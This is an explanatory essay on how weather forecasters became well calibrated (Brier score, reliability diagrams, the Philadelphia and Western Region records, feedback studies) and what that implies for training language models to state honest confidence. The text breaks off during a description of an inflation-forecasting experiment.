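# What the calibration of weather forecasters implies for training language models to state honest uncertainty

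## Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated when stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Meteorologists also call this property reliability. Weather forecasters are the standard example of people who have it, so listeners can take their probabilities more or less at face value. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also state probabilities. When a user asks for the capital of a small country and a confidence level, a model may give an answer with 70% confidence. Is that 70% as trustworthy as the forecaster's? If not, could developers make it so by training the model with the kind of score meteorologists use to evaluate forecasters?

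A single outcome provides almost no evidence about whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate. If the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, 70% may still have been the right forecast. Only a long record can show whether it rains on about 70% of the days given that forecast, and the methods for analyzing such a record come from meteorology.

### The Philadelphia record

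Words like "chance" and "likely" leave no usable record, because people disagree about what they mean. Stallard, in *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, noted that some forecasters would write "chance" for a probability of 50% and others for one below 20%. From February 1963 through January 1965, Stallard and the other forecasters at the U.S. Weather Bureau's Philadelphia airport station therefore wrote down numbers. Four times a day, the forecaster on duty assigned a probability of precipitation to each 12-hour period ahead. The event was a measurable amount, at least a hundredth of an inch, at the city's international airport. For the period 12 to 24 hours ahead, the two years produced 1,462 forecasts and 262 wet periods:

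| Stated probability | Forecasts | Wet periods | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 98% | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| 90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 80% | 35 | 28 | 80% |
| 70% | 32 | 22 | 69% |
| 60% | 61 | 37 | 61% |
| 50% | 23 | 12 | 52% |
| 40% | 49 | 18 | 37% |
| 30% | 67.5 | 22 | 33% |
| 20% | 157 | 30.5 | 19% |
| 10% | 197.5 | 20.5 | 10% |
| about 2% | 781 | 22 | 3% |

(The half-forecasts arise because Stallard divided the few forecasts of 15% and 25% equally between the neighboring rows.)

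The forecasters said 60% on 61 occasions, and rain or snow followed on 37 of them, which is 61%. A reliability diagram plots each row as a dot, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. If forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every dot lies on the diagonal. The Philadelphia dots from 10% to 80% are all within about three percentage points of it. The dots for 90% and 98% fall below it, because precipitation followed only 83% and 89% of those forecasts. Dots below the diagonal at that end indicate overconfidence, but these rows contain few forecasts. Perfect calibration would have given about 37 wet periods in the 90% row instead of the actual 34, and chance alone could produce that difference.

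The Brier score compresses the table into one number. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with outcomes coded as 1 for wet and 0 for dry, and lower is better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the period is wet and 0.36 if it is dry, so the 61 forecasts of 60% total 14.56, or 0.239 each. Over all 1,462 forecasts the score is 0.0899. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, summed the squared errors for both outcomes, "rain" and "no rain", so the original score runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice the modern one. Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, gives the halved version as the one in practical use.

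A Brier score of 0.0899 is hard to interpret without a comparison. The natural one is the score from always forecasting the base rate, the long-run frequency of the event, which meteorologists call climatology. Wet periods made up 17.9% of this record, so someone who knew that figure in advance and forecast it every time would have scored 0.1471.

### Taking the score apart

The gap between 0.0899 and 0.1471 mixes together two abilities, and a little algebra separates them. Take any row of the table, write *f* for the stated probability and *o* for the observed frequency, and the average squared error in that row is

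(*f* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*).

The term (*f* − *o*)² is the cost of a wrong label. The forecaster could remove it by relabeling the row, writing 83% wherever the old habit was to write 90%. The term *o*(1 − *o*) is the cost of not knowing which of the periods in the row will be wet, and no relabeling touches it. Averaging over the rows, with *n* forecasts in each row, *N* forecasts in all and *b* for the base rate, gives a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

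Brier score = reliability term − resolution + base-rate variance, where

- reliability term = the sum of *n*(*f* − *o*)² over the rows, divided by *N*
- resolution = the sum of *n*(*o* − *b*)² over the rows, divided by *N*
- base-rate variance = *b*(1 − *b*)

Murphy's own derivation was long. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, reaches the same result by comparing three sets of forecasts: the ones actually issued, the same ones after relabeling, and the constant base rate. The reliability term is the amount by which relabeling would improve the score. Resolution is the amount by which the relabeled forecasts beat the base rate. In Philadelphia the three scores are 0.0899, 0.0895 and 0.1471, so

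0.0899 = 0.0004 − 0.0576 + 0.1471.

Miscalibration added almost nothing to these forecasters' Brier score. Nearly all of the difference between their score and the score from always forecasting the base rate came from resolution, the degree to which their probabilities separated wet periods from dry ones. About 70% of that resolution came from the 187 occasions, 13% of the total, on which they forecast a probability of 60% or more.

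### Calibration is not knowledge

The person who repeats 17.9% every day has a reliability term of zero, which is better calibration than Philadelphia achieved, but the forecast is useless to anyone deciding whether to pour concrete tomorrow. Stallard wrote that forecasting near the average at all times would give excellent agreement and serve very little purpose. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), the standard mathematical treatment of the subject, likewise describes base-rate forecasts as calibrated by construction. Calibration constrains what forecasters may say given what they know, but it does not require them to know much.

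The same Philadelphia staff also made 731 forecasts for the period 36 to 48 hours ahead, about which they knew less. These forecasts stayed roughly reliable. Seven of the ten forecasts of 70% came true, as did 14 of the 27 forecasts of 60%, and the average error was 4 percentage points. But only 40 forecasts were now 60% or higher. The Brier score decomposes as 0.131 = 0.004 − 0.018 + 0.145. Resolution, the second term, had fallen by more than two thirds, while the difficulty of the task, measured by the base-rate variance, had barely changed.

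Stallard measured how much the forecasts improved on the historical base rate of 22.5%, and this improvement fell from 41% to 5% at the longer range. The 5% is somewhat too low because Stallard averaged the percentages row by row, and one row at the longer range holds a single forecast of 90% for a period that stayed dry, which enters the average at −1,925%. Pooling all the counts before taking the percentage gives 40% and 11%. On either calculation, the forecasts lost most of their advantage over the base rate but kept most of their calibration.

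Calibration and resolution can also move in opposite directions. Brown reports on two experienced forecasters who gave probabilities of aircraft icing near several large American cities. Their outlooks for 12 to 18 hours ahead were well calibrated, but when they gave a 50% chance of icing in the next one to eight hours, it occurred about a quarter of the time. The short-range forecasts still beat the base rate by 24%, compared with 17% for the outlooks, because the forecasters were much better at telling icy conditions from ice-free ones at short range. A user with access to the past record would have preferred the short-range forecasts and corrected them, but one who took the probabilities at face value might have been better off with the outlooks.

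A raw Brier score depends heavily on how often the event occurs. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a rain forest where it rains almost daily. A forecaster who gives a 95% chance of rain every day gets an excellent Brier score there without showing any skill. Comparing the score with that of a forecast that always gives the base rate corrects for this.

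### Why the errors are squared

Squaring the errors matters a great deal once a forecaster knows about the score and wants to do well on it. Brier worried about forecasters who "play the system" by studying how different forecasts affect their scores instead of studying the weather. The remedy is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when forecasters report the probability they actually believe. The rule is strictly proper if no other report does as well.

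The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes two lines. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability of rain is *q* and reports *p*. The expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²
= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The report *p* appears only in (*p* − *q*)², which reaches its minimum of zero when *p* = *q*. Reporting a number above or below *q* therefore worsens the forecaster's expected score.

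A linear score, which penalizes the distance between forecast and outcome without squaring it, rewards exaggeration. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain why in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*. The expected penalty is a straight line in the forecast *p*, so it is lowest at one end. Forecasters who think rain more likely than not therefore minimize their expected penalty by announcing 100%, and those who think it less likely than not do so by announcing 0%. The 61 Philadelphia forecasts of 60% had an average linear penalty of 0.479. If the forecasters had said 100% all 61 times, the average would have fallen to 0.393, even though it didn't rain on 24 of those occasions. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration would have raised the average penalty from 0.239 to 0.393.

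The logarithmic score is the other proper rule in wide use, and Gneiting and Raftery trace it back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever then happened. For a forecaster who believes 70%, the expected penalties under the three rules are:

| Report | Linear | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
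| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

The honest forecast gets the best score in the Brier and logarithmic columns but not in the linear one. The main practical difference between the two proper rules is the infinite logarithmic penalty in the last row. In Philadelphia, two periods stayed dry after forecasts of about 98%. Each received a Brier penalty of 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, and would have received a logarithmic penalty of 3.9. Had either forecast been 100%, the logarithmic average for the whole two years would have been infinite. Some people consider that the right penalty for false certainty, while others consider it a reason to use the Brier score.

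Under a proper score, forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe, but this does not make their beliefs accurate. Jolliffe and Stephenson also point out that a score measured as a percentage improvement over the base rate is no longer strictly proper when the base rate comes from the same sample of forecasts, although the gain from misreporting beliefs shrinks as the sample grows.

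### How a language model comes to state a probability

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, a large neural network computes a probability for every possible next token, and the system picks one. Developers build such a model in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes for lay readers. During pre-training, they run the network through an immense quantity of text and repeatedly adjust its weights, the strengths of its internal connections. The usual objective is the logarithmic score of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Training therefore uses a proper scoring rule from the start, but the rule scores predictions of text, so it rewards truth only so far as truth helps to predict what people wrote.

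Post-training then turns this base model into something people can use. It combines further training on chosen examples with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a reward function grades them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make highly graded outputs more likely. The grades may reflect human preferences. For mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the result against a known correct answer (the ground truth), developers commonly use a correctness reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer, and an admission of ignorance the same reward as an error. Because stated confidence does not affect the reward, they and others have tried adding a proper scoring rule to it.

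A model's confidence can mean two things. The first is the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, which anyone with access to the network can read off. The second is verbalized confidence, the number the model writes when a user asks how confident it is, which resembles a forecaster's announcement. The model generates this number as it generates any other text, and the mechanism doesn't require it to match the token probabilities. In machine translation, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) found no significant correlation between the two. Researchers still disagree about what the written number reflects. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) contrasts two explanations, a simple readout of token probabilities and a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

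Token probabilities are an unreliable substitute. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) asked five open models, each with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights, for a best guess with a probability on four sets of questions. It then varied the text before each answer while holding the answer, and therefore its correctness, fixed. The average token score (the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities) was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it.

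### Scoring a model's confidence

All the measures used for weather forecasts also apply to language models if the event being predicted is "the answer just given is right" instead of "rain at the airport". The base rate is then the model's overall accuracy. Machine-learning researchers report Brier scores, but they rely more on two other measures.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, weighted by group size. The answers are grouped by stated confidence, typically into ten bins of equal width. ECE is similar to the reliability term but uses absolute differences instead of squared ones. If each row of the Philadelphia table counts as a group, the ECE is 0.012 at 12 to 24 hours and 0.042 at 36 to 48 hours.

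AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. For rain, wet and dry periods replace right and wrong answers, and the Philadelphia forecasts score 0.88 at the shorter range and 0.72 at the longer. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so halving all of them would ruin a forecaster's calibration without changing the score.

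ECE and AUROC therefore each miss what the other measures, and ECE is easier to game. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, stating the overall accuracy every time pushes ECE toward zero. The person who repeated 17.9% in Philadelphia would have had an ECE of exactly zero, lower than the professionals', but an AUROC of 0.5. The Brier score is harder to game because it penalizes both poor calibration and poor resolution.

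Together, AUROC and ECE give a provisional answer to the opening question, at least for the small models that Kim and Kang tested. The models' stated confidence carries some information about which answers are right, but it is badly wrong when read as a probability, the way one reads a rain forecast. Averaged over 20 combinations of model and question set, it had an AUROC of 0.70 and an ECE of 0.43. The AUROC is about the same as the Philadelphia forecasters achieved two days ahead, and the ECE is ten times theirs, though the comparison is loose because trivia and rain differ in difficulty. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual pattern behind such figures, which is that models state confidence near the top of the range whether or not they are doing well.

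## How weather forecasters came to state probabilities that match events

Weather services in the United States and western Europe began issuing regular forecasts between 1850 and 1870, but gave little thought to scoring them until the 1880s. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) traces the first serious debate about scoring to a short article by Finley on tornadoes. His forecasts had been right more than 95% of the time, but critics soon pointed out that he would have been right more often if he had always forecast no tornado.

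### Tornadoes in 1884

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the U.S. Army Signal Corps made experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern states. Twice a day, Finley judged whether conditions in each district were favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes, usually over the next 8 hours. Finley counted "favorable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavorable" as a forecast of none, which gives this record:

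| Forecast | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Unfavorable | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right in 2,708 of 2,803 tornado forecasts, or 96.6%. Two months after Finley's article appeared, G. K. Gilbert replied that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Within six months, Gilbert and two others had proposed better measures. A hundred warnings scattered at random over the 2,803 forecasts would have coincided with a tornado about 1.8 times. To correct for these chance hits, Gilbert subtracted 1.8 from both the 28 hits and the 123 occasions that had a warning, a tornado or both, then divided the first result by the second to get 0.22. The philosopher C. S. Peirce asked what mixture of an infallible forecaster and a random guesser would produce the same table. The infallible share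 is 0.52, which is the share of tornadoes that Finley warned of (55%) minus the share of quiet periods that also got a warning (2.6%). The mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed an index that gives 0.14. Murphy notes that meteorologists still use these measures, in some cases because later researchers rediscovered them.

Read as probabilities of 100% and 0%, Finley's forecasts have a Brier score of 0.034, almost twice as bad as the 0.018 that comes from always forecasting the base rate. Yet tornadoes followed 28% of the "favorable" forecasts and only 0.9% of the "unfavorable" ones. If Finley had announced those two percentages instead, the score would have been 14% better than the base rate's. Doolittle's index measures exactly this improvement, which is why it also came to 0.14. Finley's forecasts contained real information about tornadoes, but the yes-or-no format hid it. A forecaster could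 not have known the two percentages in advance, but could learn them by keeping such a record.

### Putting numbers on doubt

In *The early history of probability forecasts*, Murphy (1998) found probabilities and odds in some forecasts that were more than 200 years old. Historians had generally credited the first probability forecasts to W. E. Cooke, who in 1906 described forecasts for Western Australia that carried grades of confidence. Readers can tell from a grade which forecasts deserve more trust, but it becomes a probability only when someone counts how often forecasts with that grade come true.

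By 1920, the Weather Bureau office at Roswell, New Mexico, was issuing rain forecasts for the Pecos Valley as percentages, and C. Hallenbeck described the method that year. Wilks suggests in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* that Hallenbeck's may be the first account of recognizably modern probability forecasts, because the forecasts attached a number to a clearly defined event.

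Percentages also let people who use forecasts decide when to act based on their own costs. Wilks credits J. C. Thompson (1950) with what seems to be the first statement of the simplest case, in which protection against rain costs *C* and rain without protection causes a loss of *L*. To minimize average cost, a user should pay for protection whenever the probability of rain exceeds *C*/*L*. If covering fresh concrete costs $100 and a ruined slab costs $1,000, the builder should cover it at any probability above 10%. Someone with a different ratio of cost to loss needs a different threshold, but a forecaster who says only "rain" or "no rain" has in effect chosen one threshold for everybody. The rule works only if the stated probabilities are calibrated, or if the user knows how to correct them.

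Glenn Brier of the Weather Bureau published a paper on verifying forecasters' confidence in 1944 and introduced the Brier score in 1950. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Frederick Sanders studied forecasters who assigned probabilities to many kinds of weather events, and found that they had skill up to three days ahead. In 1958, fifteen years before Murphy's decomposition, Sanders also separated calibration from resolution. He expressed a forecaster's score as a percentage improvement over the base rate, with 100 as a perfect score, and divided the missing points into a penalty for each. Stallard later scored the Philadelphia forecasts this way.

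Local trials ran alongside this work. In the winter of 1949–50, forecasters at Salt Lake City attached confidence factors to their rain and temperature forecasts. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) lists the private Travelers Weather Service at Hartford, Connecticut, as the first office to give the public regular probabilities of precipitation, starting in 1955. The government's offices at Los Angeles and San Francisco followed in 1956 and 1957. After four winters of results from San Francisco, H. E. Root concluded that experienced forecasters could give economically useful probabilities of rain up to two days ahead.

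### The Western Region trials

In June 1965, George Cressman of the Weather Bureau wrote to the regional directors that probability was the most practical language for telling the public about uncertainty. He expected that the public would need educating first and that some forecasters would need brief training. The following winter, forecasters in the western states were still making test forecasts that were not for public release, although histories date the nationwide program to 1965. *Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs* (Diemer, 1966) describes how the Western Region ran the tests.

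As in Philadelphia, the event was at least a hundredth of an inch of precipitation, here measured at each station's official gauge. From October through March, forecasters at six regional centers and 26 local stations gave probabilities for five periods covering the next 72 hours, generally four times a day. They could choose only 0, 2, 5 or 10%, or a higher multiple of ten up to 100%. The centers sent out their probabilities as guidance, and the local forecasters saw them before choosing their own.

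For every forecast, someone at the station entered the squared error on a data sheet by hand. The stations mailed the sheets each week to the regional office in Salt Lake City, where staff calculated each station's improvement over the base rate and returned the results monthly. For the first 36 hours, local forecasters beat the base rate by an average of 21%, compared with 14% for the centers' guidance. From 36 to 72 hours, the figures were 6% and 3%.

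A second group of 16 stations joined for January through March 1966. At the end of each month, their forecasters tallied the results and plotted their own reliability curves on a printed graph, one for each of the three forecast periods. The stations sent the graphs to Salt Lake City, where staff added comments and mailed them back. Under the instructions, forecasters were to get their reliability right first, and only then to use high and low probabilities as often as they could without losing reliability.

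By that time, the regional staff had three months of results from the first group and could warn that forecasters tended to overforecast when they used high probabilities, and that stations in dry places had to be especially careful. Where it rains on 4% of occasions, a forecast of 20% is already five times the usual chance. In Las Vegas, the center's guidance for the first 36 hours beat the base rate in only one month of six, by 3%, and Diemer attributed the poor result to considerable overforecasting. The local forecasters did better than the guidance every month but beat the base rate in only three.

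Diemer judged that nine of the 16 stations that plotted curves had achieved good reliability and five needed more training, while two had sent too little data. Diemer also reported that skill rose at most of these stations as forecasters grew used to probabilities. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about what caused the improvement, because every station practiced, received comments and drew curves at the same time, and the weather changed from month to month. A curve based on three months at one station also includes few high-probability forecasts, which had the largest errors.

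### The national record

The Weather Bureau's program added a probability of precipitation to public forecasts across the country. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, recall some initial resistance from forecasters and the public. Some of the caution was reasonable, because nobody yet had a long record showing that precipitation followed about half of the forecasts that gave it a 50% chance.

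Wilks recounts how the meteorologist Edward Epstein put a figure on this doubt in 1966. Epstein treated the true frequency of rain behind a stated probability as unknown, and described trust in the forecasters as if it came from some number *L* of earlier forecasts. Before seeing any results, Epstein thought *L* = 10 about right. On that view, the true frequency behind a forecast of 50% could quite plausibly lie anywhere from 20% to 80%. Suppose someone then checks *n* forecasts that all gave the probability *p*, and finds that rain followed *r* of them. The best estimate of the true frequency becomes

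(*Lp* + *r*) / (*L* + *n*),

which starts at the stated probability and moves toward the observed frequency *r*/*n* as the cases accumulate.

The uncertainty shrinks slowly as more forecasts are checked. With *L* = 10 and a stated probability of 50%, it starts at about 15 percentage points (one standard deviation). Ten checked forecasts, five of them followed by rain, reduce it to 11 points. Reducing it to 2.5 points takes about 390 checked forecasts. The Philadelphia forecasters gave a 50% chance for the period 12 to 24 hours ahead only 23 times in two years, so one office would need more than thirty years to check that probability to within 2.5 points.

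A national program solves this by pooling forecasts. Wilks cites a set of about 12,000 forecasts from half of 1980, enough to reduce the uncertainty to around 2.5 points, and describes the official probabilities as excellently calibrated over many years. Murphy and the decision theorist Robert Winkler had earlier examined operational and experimental programs in the United States in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. Their later review, *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984), describes the field as unique in having very large sets of probability forecasts that researchers had evaluated in detail. Other experts may be as well calibrated, but few have left a comparable record, which is a large part of why weather forecasters became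 the standard example.

However, the pooled record of an overconfident forecaster and an overcautious one can look perfectly calibrated, so a national curve on the diagonal does not prove that each forecaster is well calibrated.

### Temperature in Denver

A single probability fully describes a forecaster's uncertainty about whether at least a hundredth of an inch of rain will fall, but temperature can take many values. In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, Murphy and Winkler (1974) tested whether forecasters could be as reliable about temperature as about rain. Four forecasters at the National Weather Service's Denver office together made 254 forecasts of daily high and low temperatures from August 1972 to March 1973. They had 18 to 31 years of forecasting experience and four to eight years of experience with probabilities.

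All four forecasters began by naming a median, the temperature they judged the actual one equally likely to be above or below. Two of them then picked a temperature that split the range below the median into two equally likely parts, split the outer part again in the same way, and repeated the process above the median. This gave them one interval that should contain the actual temperature half the time and a wider one that should contain it three quarters of the time. The other two forecasters stated a probability for each of two intervals of fixed width centered on the median, one 5°F wide and one 9°F wide.

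| Method | Average stated probability | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster sets the width | 50% | 45.5% |
| Forecaster sets the width | 75% | 73.5% |
| Fixed width, 5°F | 60% | 46% |
| Fixed width, 9°F | 80% | 66% |

The two forecasters who chose their own interval widths were close to calibrated, even though their intervals were narrow. Their 50% intervals averaged 6.2°F across, while intervals based on the temperatures of the previous five years averaged 14.8°F. They were less well calibrated at longer range. Their 50% intervals for forecasts 24 hours ahead contained the actual temperature only 39% of the time, because they had barely widened them to allow for the extra uncertainty. Pooling the results also hides a difference between the two forecasters. The first forecaster's 50% intervals contained the actual temperature 37.5% of the time, and the second's did so 52.9% of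 the time.

The forecasters with fixed widths were overconfident by 14 percentage points at both widths. One explanation is that people find even-odds judgments easier than assigning a probability to a given interval. But rain forecasters also assign a probability to a given event, and they do it well, so the format can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the Denver forecasters had less practice assigning probabilities to temperature intervals. The experiment can't settle this, because different people used the two methods, with only two in each group. *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting* describes more than one experiment with this design, each with separate groups for the two methods.

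### What made rain a favorable case

Four features of the rain forecaster's task might explain the good record. The event is precisely defined as at least a hundredth of an inch of rain at a named gauge within set hours. Similar cases come up several times a day, so a forecaster can learn what 30% feels like and later check it. Forecasters usually learn the outcome within a day, while they still remember their reasoning. They also can't influence whether it rains. A language model that rates its own answer does influence the outcome, because it also produced the answer.

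These four features are candidate causes, since none of the programs described here varied them one at a time. They are also not sufficient, because the Denver temperature forecasts had all four and half of the forecasters were still badly overconfident. The rain forecasters had also seen their past probabilities of rain compared with results.

Forecasters disagreed about what a probability of precipitation should mean. In May and June 1972, Murphy and Winkler sent 1,015 questionnaires to forecasters in the National Weather Service (formerly the Weather Bureau), and 689 came back. The official probability was the chance of measurable precipitation at each point in the forecast area, averaged over all the points. Winkler and Murphy report that only 40.1% of those who replied preferred this definition. Another 35.6% preferred the chance of precipitation somewhere in the area, 14.5% preferred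 the expected share of the area that would get wet, and the rest gave other answers. The replies also indicated that forecasters sometimes used unofficial definitions when preparing their forecasts.

The third of these definitions causes no problem, because it gives the same number as the average probability across the gauges. If an area has ten gauges, the expected share that get wet is the sum of their probabilities divided by ten. The chance of rain somewhere in the area can be far higher than that average. In another 1966 paper, which Wilks summarizes, Epstein worked out the difference for circular patches of rain that fall at random. If the chance at any one point is 30% and each patch is a hundred times as large as the forecast area, the chance of rain somewhere in the area is about 35%. If each patch is the same size as the area, it is 76%. On days of scattered showers, forecasters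 who meant rain anywhere in the area could therefore state accurate probabilities that looked much too high when checked against a single gauge.

*Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) reports that about half of the forecasters said their impressions of how the public read the numbers affected their forecasts. Some moved their forecasts toward a plain yes or no, while others moved them toward the base rate. Murphy and Winkler recommended training in probability for forecasters and a brochure for everyone else.

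Forecasters disagreed about what a probability of rain meant, yet their record was reliable, possibly because the official results always came from the rain gauge. Forecasters who watched those results could learn which probabilities matched the gauge readings without agreeing on a definition. Winkler and Murphy's experiment in St. Louis is consistent with this explanation. Forecasters there gave reliable probabilities for rain at a point, the kind they issued and saw scored every day, but set the chance of rain somewhere in the area considerably too low.

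## Which kinds of feedback improve calibration

Outcome feedback tells forecasters what happened in each case, while performance feedback summarizes their own record, for example in a reliability diagram. The forecasters' good calibration is commonly explained by how quickly they learn the outcome, but this explanation doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of feedback. Forecasters in the Western Region trials had both. In principle, anyone can build the summary from the outcomes, but this requires keeping every forecast and counting, which hardly anyone can do in their head. To make another forecaster calibrated, whether a person or a language model, we need to know which of the two improved the forecasters' calibration.

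### Rain at one gauge and rain anywhere

If forecasters become calibrated by making forecasts and seeing the outcomes, they should be well calibrated on the events they have practiced forecasting and less so on similar events they haven't. The St. Louis experiment comes close to testing this. From November 1972 to March 1973, 14 National Weather Service forecasters made 771 sets of forecasts for an area with 20 rain gauges. Each set covered one 12-hour period and included the familiar official forecast (the chance of rain at an average point), the chance of rain at each of five named gauges, the share of gauges expected to get wet, and the chance of rain at one or more of the 20.

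Winkler and Murphy found that the average probability on the familiar forecast was within 0.2 percentage points of the observed frequency of 22.7%. The forecasters' low probabilities were slightly too high and their high ones slightly too low, but their reliability curve stayed near the diagonal. For rain somewhere in the area, their average probability was 24.0%, but it rained 33.2% of the time.

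Lack of practice is one possible reason. Another is that the forecasters misunderstood the event or gave it no separate thought. The second explanation fits the details better. Rain at any gauge is also rain in the area, so logically the area probability must be at least as high as the highest gauge probability. The two can be equal only if the forecaster is sure that any rain in the area would reach that gauge. The forecasters made them equal in 89% of the sets and set the area probability lower in another 8%. Yet in about two thirds of the periods with any rain, at least one gauge stayed dry.

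The forecasters' success with another unfamiliar quantity supports the same conclusion. They didn't normally forecast the share of gauges that would get wet, but they got it almost exactly right because the correct answer is the same number as the official forecast. In three quarters of the sets, they wrote one number for all eight questions. They seem to have used the familiar number for every question, which worked for all of them except the chance of rain somewhere in the area. They did this even though Winkler and Murphy had printed the definitions on every response sheet.

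Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Experimental Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts for a Forecast Area*, repeated the experiment in the summer of 1974 at Rapid City, South Dakota, where the nearby Black Hills make rainfall patchy. Nine forecasters made 222 sets of forecasts for an area with ten gauges. Their average probability of rain somewhere in the area was 35.6%, and it rained there 40.5% of the time, a gap small enough to be chance. Only 2% of the sets gave the area a lower probability than one of its gauges. The forecasters set the area probability 24 percentage points above the average point probability, when the correct difference was 28. The St. Louis forecasters had set it about 1 point above, when the correct difference was about 10.

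Murphy and Winkler mention no earlier practice with area forecasts at Rapid City, so lack of practice alone probably doesn't explain the error in St. Louis. The difference between the two questions is hard to overlook where rain often falls on only one side of town.

It seems that feedback on outcomes could have corrected one of the errors at Rapid City. For the gauge at Hill City, in the Black Hills, the forecasters gave an average probability of 17%, but it rained only 11% of the time. No confusion about definitions could have caused this. The forecasters expected the hills to be wet, and since the Weather Service generally observed rain at only one gauge in each forecast area, they may never have had reason to doubt it. Winkler and Murphy suggested that feedback and experience might correct the St. Louis error too, but they did not test this.

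### Two years at Zierikzee

A more direct test is to give forecasters feedback and see whether they improve. Murphy and Harald Daan did this at Zierikzee in the Netherlands. They gave forecasters feedback after the first year of an experiment, then compared the first year's forecasts with the second's. *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices* (Önkal and Muradoğlu, 1995) cites this experiment and another field study from 1985 as evidence that calibration feedback works for weather forecasters.

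This evidence is valuable because it comes from working weather forecasters, but a second year also brings more practice and different weather. Murphy and Daan acknowledged the role of practice in their title, *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts* (as given in Murphy 1985). The Western Region trials had the same weakness. Separating the effects of feedback and experience requires comparing groups that do the same task over the same period but receive different information. Most experiments of this kind were done in the laboratory.

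### What a summary adds

The best-known training study is Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), *Training for calibration*. Participants answered 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions and gave a probability that each answer was right. After every session, according to Stone and Opel (2000), *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, each participant received a personal reliability diagram and figures for calibration, overconfidence and the Brier score, then discussed them with the experimenters for 5 to 10 minutes. Calibration clearly improved, and most of the gain seems to have come from the first session.

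People don't learn much general knowledge from one session of quiz questions, and the participants' resolution did not improve. But in that time they can learn to correct the probabilities they state, for example by saying 75% where they used to say 90%. The same relabeling would have removed the reliability term from the Philadelphia forecasters' Brier score, but here the participants did it themselves.

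A correction learned on one task may be too large or too small for another. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that the improvement from training carried over to other tasks only to a limited extent, but they could not explain why. They also noted that about a third of the participants had used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before any training.

*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared outcome feedback with summaries of performance. In each of four weekly sessions, participants forecast the winners of 55 college football games and gave a probability for each forecast. Before the last three sessions, some participants received the outcomes, while others received one of three kinds of performance feedback. Calibration feedback reduced miscalibration in a single step between the second and third sessions.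 Outcome feedback had very little effect. Resolution feedback had hardly more, as one would expect, since learning that your 80% and 60% forecasts came true equally often doesn't tell you which games should have had a higher or lower probability.

Participants who received performance feedback also switched from two-digit probabilities, such as 0.73, to one-digit ones, such as 0.7.

Summaries may also help with quantities that can take many values, such as temperature, which half of the Denver forecasters had predicted with too much confidence. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, participants predicted the next values of a series by giving ranges meant to contain them with a stated probability. They were overconfident at first and improved significantly after feedback.

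### When outcomes alone help

In two experiments, outcome feedback alone improved calibration. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, gave people ten years of inflation figures for each of 20 unnamed countries. Participants forecast the next year's figure and stated how likely their forecast was to be within 20% of the true figure. One group saw the true figure after each of the first ten countries but not the last ten, and the other group never saw the true figures.

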